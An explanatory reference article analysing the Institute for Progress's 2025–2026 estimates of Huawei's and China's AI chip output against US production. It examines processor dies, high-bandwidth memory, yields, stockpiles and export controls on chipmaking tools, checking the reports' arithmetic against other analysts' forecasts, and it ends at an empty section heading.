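# The Institute for Progress's estimates of how many AI chips China can make

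## What the Institute for Progress set out to estimate

In October 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated that the Chinese company Huawei would make 1 to 4% as much AI computing power as US chip firms that year, and 1 to 2% as much in 2026. Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) took the Huawei figures in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* from outside analysts and calculated the US figures themselves. The 2026 estimate is lower mainly because they expected US production to nearly double while Huawei's stayed roughly flat.

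"US production" here means chips designed by American companies such as Nvidia, Google and Amazon, wherever they are made. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them, so the figures do not compare Chinese factories with American ones. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) states in a note that the forecast holds only if the United States and its allies keep and strengthen their controls on chipmaking machines.

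IFP opened in January 2022. Its launch statement, Institute for Progress' *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022), gives its mission as speeding up scientific, technological and industrial progress while safeguarding humanity's future. Georgia Adamson, Saif Khan, Tao Burga and Tim Fist wrote the October 2025 report. Fist directs IFP's work on emerging technology and Burga is a technology fellow, according to the Institute for Progress' *Team* page. Khan advised the Secretary of Commerce on AI policy and worked on semiconductors at the National Security Council, according to the Institute for Progress' *Saif Khan* page. Adamson now advises a centre inside the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls.

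The authors want those controls to be strict. They opposed the chip sale that prompted the October report, and they recommend that the United States and its allies sell China fewer chipmaking tools. Their argument depends heavily on the production estimate, because if Huawei cannot make many chips, withholding American ones leaves Chinese buyers short.

IFP has used the estimate in three reports, each addressed to a decision in Washington:

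- **25 October 2025**, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*: whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a planned chip with half the performance of its flagship B300 at about half the price. Blackwell is the Nvidia generation to which both belong.
- **7 December 2025**, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*: whether to allow sales of the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper.
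- **27 March 2026**, Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026): whether H200s for China displace orders from US customers, a test that a new export rule had made a condition of each licence.

A later Institute for Progress report, dated 19 October 2026 on the institute's *Georgia Adamson* page, argues that the federal government could use its existing powers to double the American lead in AI by the end of 2027.

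### The parts of an AI chip

An AI chip is a finished data-centre processor for training or running AI models. Its makers need processor dies, high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging that joins them.

The processor die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations. A factory prints circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, one layer at a time and then cuts the wafer into dies. Analysts describe a factory's size by its wafer capacity, the number of wafers it can process in a month, without subtracting for defects. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's dies on a process of the 7-nanometre class. The nanometre figure names a generation of manufacturing technology and no longer measures anything on the chip, but a smaller number means more densely packed transistors. TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell dies on a 4-nanometre process.

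A processor die needs data quickly to be of much use. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside it and holds the AI model, the input and the results of the calculations. Manufacturers make HBM by etching vertical channels through ordinary memory dies, filling the channels with copper and bonding eight or twelve dies into a stack. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market. China hopes to make its own HBM in quantity, mainly through a memory company called CXMT.

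Packaging is the last step. The packager mounts the processor dies and the memory stacks close together on a base that carries the wiring between them. A B300 has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the chip IFP bases most of its Chinese figures on, also has two dies, and IFP counts eight stacks for it in its calculations.

No amount of one part makes up for a shortage of another. As the Institute for Progress explains in its March 2026 report, spare wafer capacity or spare memory yields no extra chips if nobody can package them. For the Ascend 910C the rule looks like this:

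finished chips = the smallest of (working dies ÷ 2), (HBM stacks ÷ 8) and (packaging capacity in chips), multiplied by the share that survives packaging

If Huawei had a million working dies and 800,000 HBM stacks, it would have enough dies for 500,000 chips but enough memory for only 100,000. After making those, it would have 800,000 dies left over. A forecast that counts only dies can therefore be several times too high. Huawei could store the leftover dies, though, and use them in chips later if it got more memory.

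Yield is the share of dies, or of packaged chips, that work. Losses at each stage multiply, so if half the dies work and four-fifths of the packaged chips do, a factory gets 40% of the chips its wafers could have produced. Adamson and colleagues cite yield estimates of 5 to 20% for Huawei's Ascend chips, against a likely 60 to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwells. At the top of Huawei's range, the same wafers would produce four times as many working chips as at the bottom.

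### The units

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be useful, so IFP converts them all to a common unit. It starts from total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Many chips work at several bit lengths, and their TPP is the highest of the resulting products.

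The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The B300 performs about 15,000 trillion per second on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 60,000.

One B300-equivalent is the TPP of one B300 chip. By IFP's figures, 275,000 Ascend 910Cs equal about 55,000 B300-equivalents, so one Ascend 910C counts as about 0.2 and each of its two dies as about 0.1. US production in 2025 was 3.67 million B300-equivalents.

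TPP somewhat overstates the performance of the newest American chips. It counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one, but a 4-bit number stores less information, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) reported in December 2025 that AI companies were not yet using the Blackwells' extra 4-bit speed for training. Hopper and Ascend chips cannot do 4-bit calculations at all. At 8 bits, a B300 does about 5,000 trillion operations per second and an Ascend 910C about 1,500, so the Huawei chip is worth 0.3 of a B300, compared with 0.2 under TPP. Using 8-bit speeds would raise Huawei's share of the total by up to half, but that share would still be a few per cent. Comparing peak speeds also favours Huawei in one respect, because it leaves out software and reliability, and IFP rates Huawei's chips below Nvidia's on both.

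The percentages also depend on whose production is the denominator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei at about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 4% in 2026, on the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in the first year and two million in the second. Those percentages look higher than IFP's partly because Nvidia accounts for only 63% of US production in IFP's model. Measured against Nvidia alone, IFP's range for Huawei would be about 2 to 6% in 2025 and 1 to 4% in 2026, which agrees fairly well with the Council's estimate.

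### What the export controls restrict

The United States controls finished AI chips by their speed. For chips with high performance per square millimetre, a licence requirement starts at a TPP of 1,600. The H200's TPP is almost ten times that threshold, and the B30A's, on its reported specifications, is more than eighteen times. Washington can approve licences, and much of the dispute over the controls has been about when it should.

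Restrictions on memory came later, in December 2024, when the United States began restricting sales of HBM to all of China. Huawei bought a stock of Korean HBM before the rule took effect. Another rule, published in January 2025 after Huawei had illicitly obtained processor dies from TSMC, requires contract chipmakers such as TSMC to check their customers more carefully.

The controls on chipmaking tools do the most to limit what China can make for itself. The critical tools are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest patterns, and chipmakers need them to make chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre class at competitive yields, but China cannot buy them. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre-class dies with older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print through a film of water and come mainly from the Dutch company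 ASML.

As of October 2025, most exports of immersion DUV machines to China were restricted, but ASML could still sell less advanced models such as the NXT:1980 to most Chinese buyers, according to Adamson and colleagues. Those models are good enough for 7-nanometre-class dies and advanced HBM. Chinese toolmakers had no share of the market for immersion machines, although Chinese firms were reportedly testing a prototype for the much coarser 28-nanometre class. ASML sold its first commercial immersion machine in 2003, and TSMC began 7-nanometre production 15 years later, in 2018.

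These limits were still in force well into 2026. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026*, a June 2026 summary from a think tank in Bratislava, names lithography and memory as China's hardest bottlenecks. It puts Chinese processor manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC, and CXMT three to four years behind the leading memory makers. It is less clear how long the controls will stay as they are. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, describes the United States as facing a choice between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls robustly.

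### Domestic production, Huawei's shipments and total supply

Much of the confusion about China's AI chips comes from mixing up the number China can make alone, the number Huawei ships, and the number Chinese buyers obtain from all sources, even though one can rise while another falls.

The number of AI chips China can make alone depends on domestic supplies of every part: dies from SMIC or another Chinese foundry, memory from CXMT, and packaging. Controls on chipmaking tools are meant to limit this output, but there is little evidence of how large it is. Adamson and colleagues warn that production forecasts for China generally come from models of factory capacity. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart by October 2025 contained TSMC dies and Korean memory. The authors acknowledge that China might not yet have made a Huawei AI chip at production volume from domestic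 parts.

Huawei's shipments include chips that it assembles from such foreign stock, so they can exceed domestic production for as long as the stock lasts. IFP thinks China's own HBM production could support at most the 275,000 Ascend 910Cs mentioned above, or 55,000 B300-equivalents, in 2026. That is below even the low end of its range for Huawei that year, which is 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. Either Huawei draws on stored memory to make up the difference, or the memory forecast is too low. The headline figure of 1 to 2% therefore can't simply be read as what China can make without foreign help.

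Besides Huawei, Cambricon and subsidiaries of Alibaba and Baidu also design AI chips in China. The brokerage Bernstein put the combined output of Huawei's domestic rivals at half of Huawei's in 2025. Adamson and colleagues apply that ratio to 2026 and estimate 167,000 B300-equivalents for all Chinese makers, about 2.4% of US production. IFP has not always distinguished Huawei's share from China's. In October the 1 to 4% and 1 to 2% were Huawei's share, but its December report gives the same percentages as China's.

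The total supply of AI chips to Chinese buyers is domestic output plus imports, both legal and smuggled. This total is what matters for how much AI China can train and run. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly argues that, in American sales, the number of chips China can amass matters far more than which models it may buy. Adamson and colleagues assume that smugglers would take the same 4% share of US production in 2026 as in 2024. That would be 276,000 B300-equivalents, well above the 167,000 from all Chinese makers.

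IFP measures the American lead by dividing the AI computing power that US buyers obtain in a year by the amount Chinese buyers obtain. This ratio, called the compute advantage in this reference, is 31 in 2026 with no exports and no smuggling. It falls to 11.7 if chips are smuggled at the assumed rate and US supply can expand to meet that demand, even though Chinese factories make the same number of chips in both cases.

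In March 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the new export rule could allow licensed sales of up to one million chips to China, nearly all of them H200s, and that these would give China about four times the computing power it could manufacture that year. A million H200s equal roughly 263,000 B300-equivalents by total processing performance (TPP). The March comparison therefore seems to be based on Chinese production of about 66,000 B300-equivalents, which is near the bottom of the October range for Huawei. IFP's earlier figure for all Chinese makers was 167,000, which would make the million chips equal to about 1.6 times domestic output.

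## How to calculate China's output

In October 2025, Adamson and colleagues made separate comparisons of processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and finished chips. For finished chips, they took outside analysts' forecasts of Huawei's output and converted them to B300-equivalents. They used the die and memory comparisons to explain why those forecasts are so low, not to calculate the number of chips.

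On the Chinese side IFP did the conversions and averages, but nearly all the inputs are other people's.

### Processor dies

IFP starts from SMIC's wafer capacity, which it takes from SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). SemiAnalysis, a consultancy, puts SMIC's capacity for the 7-nanometre class and better at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls these figures conservative. CSIS, another Washington think tank, gives similar figures in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Its sources said early in 2025 that SMIC was making about 20,000 such wafers a month and aimed for 50,000 by the end of the year. IFP also used a market research firm's private estimate for all Chinese chipmakers, which outsiders can't check. It takes its figure for worldwide capacity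 from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association.

TSMC packs transistors more densely than SMIC, so each of its wafers is worth more. IFP adjusts for this using the number of transistors per square millimetre. SMIC's 7-nanometre process has 89 million. TSMC's processes have 114 million at 7 nanometres, 141 million at 5, 212 million at 3 and 313 million at 2.

To average the TSMC densities, IFP needs each process's share of capacity. The shares it gives for 2025 contain a mistake, because 35, 37, 28 and 7% add up to 107%. The PDF and the web version have the same numbers. The 7% for the 2-nanometre process is probably the error, since the other three shares already add up to 100%. IFP's mix for 2026 supports this. Reducing 35, 37 and 28 by 28% each gives, after rounding, the 25, 27 and 20% that IFP uses for the older processes that year, and 2-nanometre wafers make up the remaining 28%.

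Without the stray 7%, the average wafer on the American side has 1.7 times SMIC's transistor density. Adding up all four shares as they stand gives 1.95 times. The mistake therefore changes the result by at most 15%.

After adjusting for density, IFP finds that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity in 2025. Removing that adjustment gives 18 to 22 times as many actual wafers, or roughly 800,000 to a million a month for the United States and its partners if China's capacity was SMIC's 45,000. IFP assumed that China would stay at 89 million transistors per square millimetre. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the process SMIC now uses for Huawei's newest chips at 113 million, which would reduce the adjusted ratio by about a fifth for wafers made with that process.

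IFP next adjusts for yield. It averages two estimates for Huawei's chips, 5% and 20%, to get 12.5%. The 20% comes from CSIS, whose source said that about 16 of the 80 dies on a wafer work fully. The 5% appears to come from a post on X, and IFP gives it equal weight. For the American side, IFP uses 60%, the bottom of its range for Nvidia. Dividing 60 by 12.5 gives 4.8, and multiplying 35 and 38 by 4.8 gives 168 and 182, which IFP rounds to 170 to 180.

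Other analysts thought SMIC was doing better. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) gives an estimate of about 30% from the bank Mizuho. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, pass on a figure of nearly 40% from the Financial Times. The choice matters a lot, as this table shows for an American yield of 60%:

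| Chinese yield | Where it comes from | American lead in working dies |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | A post on X, apparently | 420 to 456 times |
| 12.5% | IFP's average | 168 to 182 times |
| 20% | CSIS | 105 to 114 times |
| 30% | Mizuho | 70 to 76 times |
| 40% | Financial Times | 53 to 57 times |

CSIS's sources rejected the 40% figure. CSIS suggests the figure might include dies that work at reduced performance, for which Huawei has few buyers. Nvidia sells such dies with the faulty parts switched off. If IFP's 60% for Nvidia includes them and its 12.5% for Huawei leaves them out, the comparison exaggerates the gap between the two companies. Large dies are also hard for any company to make without defects. When Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020, only about 41.5% of its dies were free of them.

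### Memory

For memory, IFP again relies on SemiAnalysis, which forecast that CXMT would make 40,000 HBM stacks in 2025 and 2.2 million in 2026. IFP assumes that each stack has twelve layers and holds 24 gigabytes, or 192 gigabits, which puts CXMT's 2026 output at 0.42 billion gigabits. TrendForce, a market research firm, expected the whole world to ship 30 billion. Without CXMT's share, that is about 70 times CXMT's output. The same method gives a ratio of about 3,090 for 2025.

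Most of the memory behind what IFP calls an American advantage is Korean. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of the HBM market at nearly 60% by revenue and Samsung's at roughly 20%, which leaves about a fifth for Micron, the only large American producer. The ratio therefore compares China's own output with the memory that American chip designers can buy, mostly from an ally.

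Dividing 2.2 million stacks by eight, the number in each Ascend 910C, gives IFP's limit of 275,000 chips. The assumption that each stack holds 24 gigabytes doesn't affect this limit, because IFP counts stacks, not gigabytes. It could matter if Huawei redesigned the chip to use fewer, larger stacks. The 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, or 16 per stack, and six 24-gigabyte stacks would hold 144. At six stacks per chip, CXMT's output would be enough for about 367,000 chips.

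IFP also leaves out packaging losses. CSIS's sources said about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. At that rate, Huawei would get only about 206,000 working chips from CXMT's memory.

SMIC could supply the dies for 275,000 chips with a small part of its capacity. At 80 dies a wafer and IFP's yield of 12.5%, each wafer produces ten working dies. The chips use two dies each, or 550,000 in total, which would take 55,000 wafers a year, or about 4,600 a month. That is less than 8% of the 60,000 wafers a month forecast for 2026. Even at a yield of 5%, the share would be less than a fifth.

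If SMIC instead made only Ascend dies in 2026, at CSIS's yield of 20%, Huawei would have enough for about 4.3 million finished 910Cs after packaging losses. Patel and colleagues similarly think Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory, compared with about 300,000 with the memory they expected it to have. SMIC would not do this, because it has phone chips to make and other customers to serve, but it has the capacity to make many more Ascend dies.

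The ratio of 170 to 180 is a poor measure of China's output because the supply of memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. If SMIC doubled its yield, the ratio would halve, but Huawei would have more spare dies and no more chips. In its December report, the Institute for Progress cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's production of Ascend dies would grow about 2.75 times between the first and last quarters of 2026. Without more memory, the extra dies would go into storage. The ratio also counts all the advanced wafers on the American side, including those that become phone and laptop processors.

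(One figure in the SemiAnalysis study looks wrong. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would give millions of Ascend dies a month. But 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies, working or not. Millions a year would make sense.)

The case for a memory limit therefore depends on the forecast for CXMT, which is hard to make. CXMT has plenty of wafer capacity. It could process a little over 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025, nearly all for ordinary memory, and Patel and colleagues think that less than half of China's capacity would be enough for tens of millions of HBM stacks. But CXMT lacked the equipment to convert its production lines to HBM, so the forecast of 2.2 million stacks is a guess about how quickly it would install that equipment and get good yields from it. Patel and colleagues call the conversion inevitable and their own estimate somewhat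 conservative. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* forecasts enough HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 chips, more than twice IFP's number.

### Huawei's finished chips

For 2025, Adamson and colleagues collected five estimates of Huawei's production, from SemiAnalysis, the brokerage Bernstein, Bloomberg, the Financial Times and the US Commerce Department. They converted each to B300-equivalents. The older Ascend 910B has only one die, so it counts for half as much as a 910C. Bernstein's estimate falls within the range that the other four span:

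| Forecaster | Chips in 2025 | B300-equivalents in 2025 | B300-equivalents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | No more than 200,000 | 40,000 | No forecast used |
| Financial Times | 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs | 50,000 | No forecast used |
| Bloomberg | Equal to about 475,000 910Cs | 95,000 | 160,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 others | 146,000 | 62,000 |

The SemiAnalysis row shows how the conversion works: 653,000 × 0.2 plus 152,000 × 0.1 is about 146,000.

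The bottom of the range is less reliable than it looks. The Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000 chips was a maximum, and it equals 40,000 B300-equivalents only if every chip was a 910C. Patel and colleagues thought 200,000 was far too low. Mizuho's forecast of 700,000 chips, which IFP did not use, would equal roughly 70,000 to 140,000 B300-equivalents, depending on the mix of chip models.

The estimate at the top of the range, from SemiAnalysis, includes chips with dies from TSMC as well as from SMIC, so it doesn't measure what China can make alone. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei's numbers for 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies.

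There are only two forecasts for 2026. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to fall by more than half as its foreign memory ran out, while Bloomberg expected it to rise by about two-thirds. IFP's statement that Huawei would stay "relatively stagnant" describes the range as a whole, but neither forecaster predicted stagnation.

The low forecast and the memory calculation come from the same SemiAnalysis study. The forecast of 62,000 B300-equivalents is about 310,000 910Cs, close to the 275,000 that IFP calculates from CXMT's memory. This agreement is not extra evidence, because if SemiAnalysis was wrong about CXMT, both numbers are wrong.

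IFP averages these two forecasts to get 111,000, then adds 50% for Huawei's rivals to reach 167,000 for all Chinese makers. Bernstein is the only source for the 50% figure.

This total may mislead because it is based on an average of two forecasts, one in which Huawei runs short of memory and one in which it makes many more chips. Adding half to each forecast gives 93,000 or 240,000 B300-equivalents for all Chinese makers, about 1.3% or 3.5% of American production. The added half is also hard to reconcile with the memory limit. If CXMT can supply only enough HBM for 55,000 B300-equivalents, Huawei's rivals can't add to that unless they have stored or smuggled memory, or use some other kind.

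### American production

IFP's own work is most substantial on the American side. For 2025, Adamson and colleagues start with Nvidia's sales and proceed as follows:

1. In the first half of its 2026 financial year, Nvidia earned $68.0 billion of its $90.8 billion revenue from data-centre computing, or 74.9%. Analysts expected $206.6 billion for the full year, so IFP puts the year's data-centre computing revenue at $154.7 billion. The financial year runs from February 2025 to January 2026, and IFP treats it as calendar 2025.
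2. Reports said that 80% of the chips Nvidia sold were Blackwells, and IFP treats the rest as H100s, from the Hopper generation. It gives the average Blackwell a price of about $45,800 and a total processing performance (TPP) of 42,667, a simple average of three models. The revenue then corresponds to 2.97 million Blackwells and 743,000 H100s.
3. Divided by the B300's TPP of 60,000, the Blackwells are worth 2.11 million B300-equivalents and the H100s 0.20 million, or 2.31 million together.
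4. Nvidia used 63% of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging method that almost all American AI chips need. Dividing 2.31 million by 0.63 gives 3.67 million for all American designers.

For 2026 IFP changes method and uses Nvidia's installed stock, meaning all the Nvidia AI chips in use. The stock was 1.02 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2024, and production in 2025 brought it to 3.34 million. IFP assumes that it will grow 2.3 times in 2026, to 7.68 million. Nvidia must then make the difference, 4.34 million, and dividing by 0.63 again gives 6.89 million. (The appendix labels this total 2025, but it is the figure for 2026.)

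The packaging step assumes that chips from Google, Amazon and others get as much TPP out of each unit of packaging as Nvidia's do. IFP calls this likely but gives no calculation. The 2026 figure depends even more on the growth assumption. If the stock doubled, American production would be about 5.3 million B300-equivalents, and if it grew 2.6 times, about 8.5 million. Huawei's share is much less sensitive to this assumption, staying between 0.7% and 3% across both cases and both Huawei forecasts.

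### Later versions of the estimate

In December 2025, the Institute for Progress reused these production figures without recalculating them, referring readers to the October report instead.

The March 2026 report also has no new production forecast. It compares China's output with a million exported chips, and the low output this implies fits the SemiAnalysis forecast for Huawei alone. IFP therefore seems to have dropped the Bloomberg forecast and the allowance for other chip designers, without explaining why.

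Feith still cited the October figures later in 2026, unchanged for both the United States and Huawei. The Hudson Institute published the text after Huawei had begun selling its next chip, the Ascend 950PR.

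## How to test the estimate against stockpiles and later evidence

Forecasts of Huawei's shipments are poor evidence of what China can make on its own unless we know which parts came from stockpiles. Huawei entered 2025 with large stocks of foreign dies and memory, and Chinese chipmakers own several hundred foreign lithography machines. Since October 2025, Huawei has also changed its chips in a way that IFP's calculation did not account for.

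### Dies from TSMC

Through 2024, Huawei illicitly obtained 2.9 million Ascend 910B dies from TSMC. IFP counts them as 290,000 B300-equivalents, about twice its highest estimate of Huawei's total 2025 output. The number of dies is uncertain, and CSIS's government sources put it at more than two million, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

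These dies could account for nearly every AI chip Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, mostly 910Cs. Those chips contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. If a quarter of the chips failed in packaging, Huawei needed 2.6 to 3.0 million dies to ship that many. The shipments therefore don't prove that SMIC made Ascend dies in large numbers.

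Patel and colleagues do think SMIC was making Ascend dies. They expected it to produce enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had memory for. SemiAnalysis had gone further in 2024, reporting that SMIC had already processed tens of thousands of Ascend wafers and that dies from TSMC were a fairly small part of the supply.

The teardowns known by October 2025 did not support this, because they showed TSMC dies and Korean memory. One of the chips was the 910C, Huawei's best that year, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. But analysts have opened only a few chips, and Huawei could have put SMIC dies in others.

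Later teardowns give better evidence about SMIC's manufacturing process, though they are of a phone chip, not an AI chip. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that the processor in a new Huawei phone was made with N+3, SMIC's latest 7-nanometre-class process. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, found that N+3 matches the transistor density of TSMC's 6-nanometre process without EUV machines. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's 2026 AI chip, the Ascend 950, is made with the same process.

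AI dies are much harder to make than phone dies because they are larger, and a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Under a simple model, yield falls exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × die area)

Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. At the same density of defects, 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. By our arithmetic, so would about 18% of the 910C's dies, which measure roughly 665 square millimetres, and 35% of the Ascend 950's, which measure about 400. These yields are calculated from the assumed 70%, not measured, but the difference between them may be why Huawei made the Ascend 950's dies smaller.

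With its smaller dies, the Ascend 950 has a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C it follows. The Council on Foreign Relations took this as a sign that SMIC might have made few or none of the earlier Ascend dies. Epoch AI expects the 950 to depend much more on SMIC, but the only Ascend teardown it cites is of the 910C.

### Stored memory

Huawei could not reach the upper forecast for 2026, 160,000 B300-equivalents, if it made only 910Cs and used only Chinese memory. Each 910C is worth 0.2 B300-equivalents, so Huawei would have to make 800,000 of them. Each uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for a total of 6.4 million stacks even if none fail in packaging. CXMT was forecast to make 2.2 million. The other 4.2 million would have to come from stockpiles or smuggling, or CXMT would have to make almost three times as many as forecast.

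Huawei did have a large store of foreign memory. Patel and colleagues count 13 million HBM stacks that China obtained from abroad, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Seven million arrived in the month between the announcement of the US restrictions on 2 December 2024 and the deadline for full compliance. They expected this memory to run out by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI thinks it lasted into 2026. Its calculation goes like this:

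1. Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. From late 2024 to the end of 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. Those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks.
3. A fifth of the chips failed in packaging, so Huawei used about 7.6 million stacks.
4. The remaining 2.8 million would go into 350,000 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

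The answer depends heavily on the number of chips used in the second step. If we use Patel and colleagues' shipment figures for all of 2024 and 2025, fewer than 600,000 stacks remain, enough for under 60,000 working chips. Epoch AI's total for 2025 is close to theirs, but it leaves out most of the 2024 chips.

Even using Epoch AI's larger estimate of what remains in storage, 2.8 million stacks, the total with CXMT's 2.2 million is five million, which is 1.4 million fewer than the upper forecast requires. Epoch AI also includes smuggled memory, but calls its estimate of the amount highly speculative. It infers the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung products.

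The forecast for CXMT may have been too high. Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese maker had yet reached volume production of HBM. Yet Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without naming a source. If the memory comes from an undisclosed Chinese factory, China can make more AI chips on its own than the public evidence suggests. If it comes from stockpiles or smugglers, Huawei's shipments have risen without any increase in what China can make.

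### Chips that need less HBM, or none

IFP's memory limit of 275,000 chips applies to the Ascend 910C. Huawei's newer chips use memory differently, and this is the most important change since IFP made its estimate.

The 950DT, one of two versions of the Ascend 950, uses four stacks of HBM, half as many as the 910C. CXMT's forecast 2.2 million stacks would be enough for 550,000 of these chips before packaging losses. Each has a TPP of about 8,000, or 0.13 B300-equivalents, so the same memory would support a total of about 73,000 B300-equivalents, a third more than IFP's limit of 55,000.

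The 950PR probably uses no HBM. Epoch AI infers from its specifications and a purported image that Huawei gave it something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. This memory moves data half as fast as the 910C's. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei partly avoids this problem by using the 950PR for the stage in which a model reads its input, which needs a lot of calculation but relatively little data from memory. Writing the answer needs faster memory, and Huawei intends the 950DT for such work.

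Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips. We have converted its breakdown to B300-equivalents:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably LPDDR, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | 100,000 |
| 910C | Stored or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 86,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 32,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 11,000 |

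On these figures, chips with Chinese HBM provide less computing power than IFP's limit of 55,000. One reason is that Epoch AI assumes five months between the start of work on a memory wafer and a finished AI chip, so much of the memory CXMT starts in 2026 is ready too late for that year's chips. Epoch AI also assumes that a quarter of CXMT's HBM goes to Huawei's rivals.

But if the 950PR's memory is Chinese and SMIC makes all the dies for the new chips, China could make about 132,000 B300-equivalents of Huawei chips from its own parts, well over twice IFP's limit. Nobody has publicly confirmed either condition, and peak speed overstates the performance of a chip with slow memory. Even so, IFP's limit no longer works as a ceiling on all Huawei AI chips.

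### Chipmaking tools

Huawei uses up its stocks of dies and memory as it makes chips, but a lithography machine can print wafers for years, so a stock of machines matters more for later output.

Immersion DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. They can't print the finest patterns of a 7-nanometre-class chip in one exposure, so chipmakers split each pattern across two, three or four exposures. This method, called multi-patterning, takes more machine time and creates more chances for defects.

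In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) say that a 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps and that about a dozen of its layers need multi-patterning. They estimate that Chinese factories use one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

ASML sold 129 immersion machines in 2024, and Fedasiuk and Torres think that about 90 went to Chinese buyers. Each can in theory make 2.4 million wafer exposures a year. If a finished wafer needs 92 to 116 exposures (80, plus one to three more for each of a dozen layers), those 90 machines could complete about 1.9 to 2.3 million wafers a year. That is roughly three times SMIC's forecast capacity for 2026. Real output would be much lower, because machines stop for maintenance and Chinese firms also need them for memory and older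 kinds of chips.

Fedasiuk and Torres conclude that China's several hundred immersion machines will almost certainly be able to print "millions" of high-end dies in 2026. They cite Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies, which would make 800,000 910Cs, or 160,000 B300-equivalents. That is the top of IFP's range, so their finding is compatible with IFP's estimate. Their finding also concerns only how many dies China can print, and IFP already expected Huawei to have more dies than memory.

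China has kept buying chipmaking tools. Patel and colleagues say that in 2024 Huawei spent $7.3 billion on them, having bought almost none in 2022, and that CXMT stockpiled years' worth. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) reported in March that China's imports of chipmaking equipment were still growing, though more slowly, and were increasingly going to a few major manufacturing centres.

These purchases take time to affect production. A factory needs clean rooms and a full set of other machines to use with each lithography tool, and its engineers then have to raise the yield. Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity will grow gradually through 2027.

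Tools for making memory could matter more than lithography machines because Huawei is short of memory. SemiAnalysis, whose estimates Epoch AI uses, puts CXMT's HBM wafer starts at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Export controls on the tools CXMT needs have gaps. It can still buy equipment from Japanese suppliers to make the vertical channels in HBM, according to Patel and colleagues, and it can use older bonding machines at lower speed.

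Imported machines also leave China dependent on foreign help. An immersion machine needs specialised maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does this at the Chinese factory. If ASML stopped, spare parts and local engineers might keep the machines running for a while, but the machines' output would become less certain. Some parts would probably still arrive, because component makers in countries without matching controls, such as Switzerland, can keep supplying China.

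### Forecasts made since October 2025

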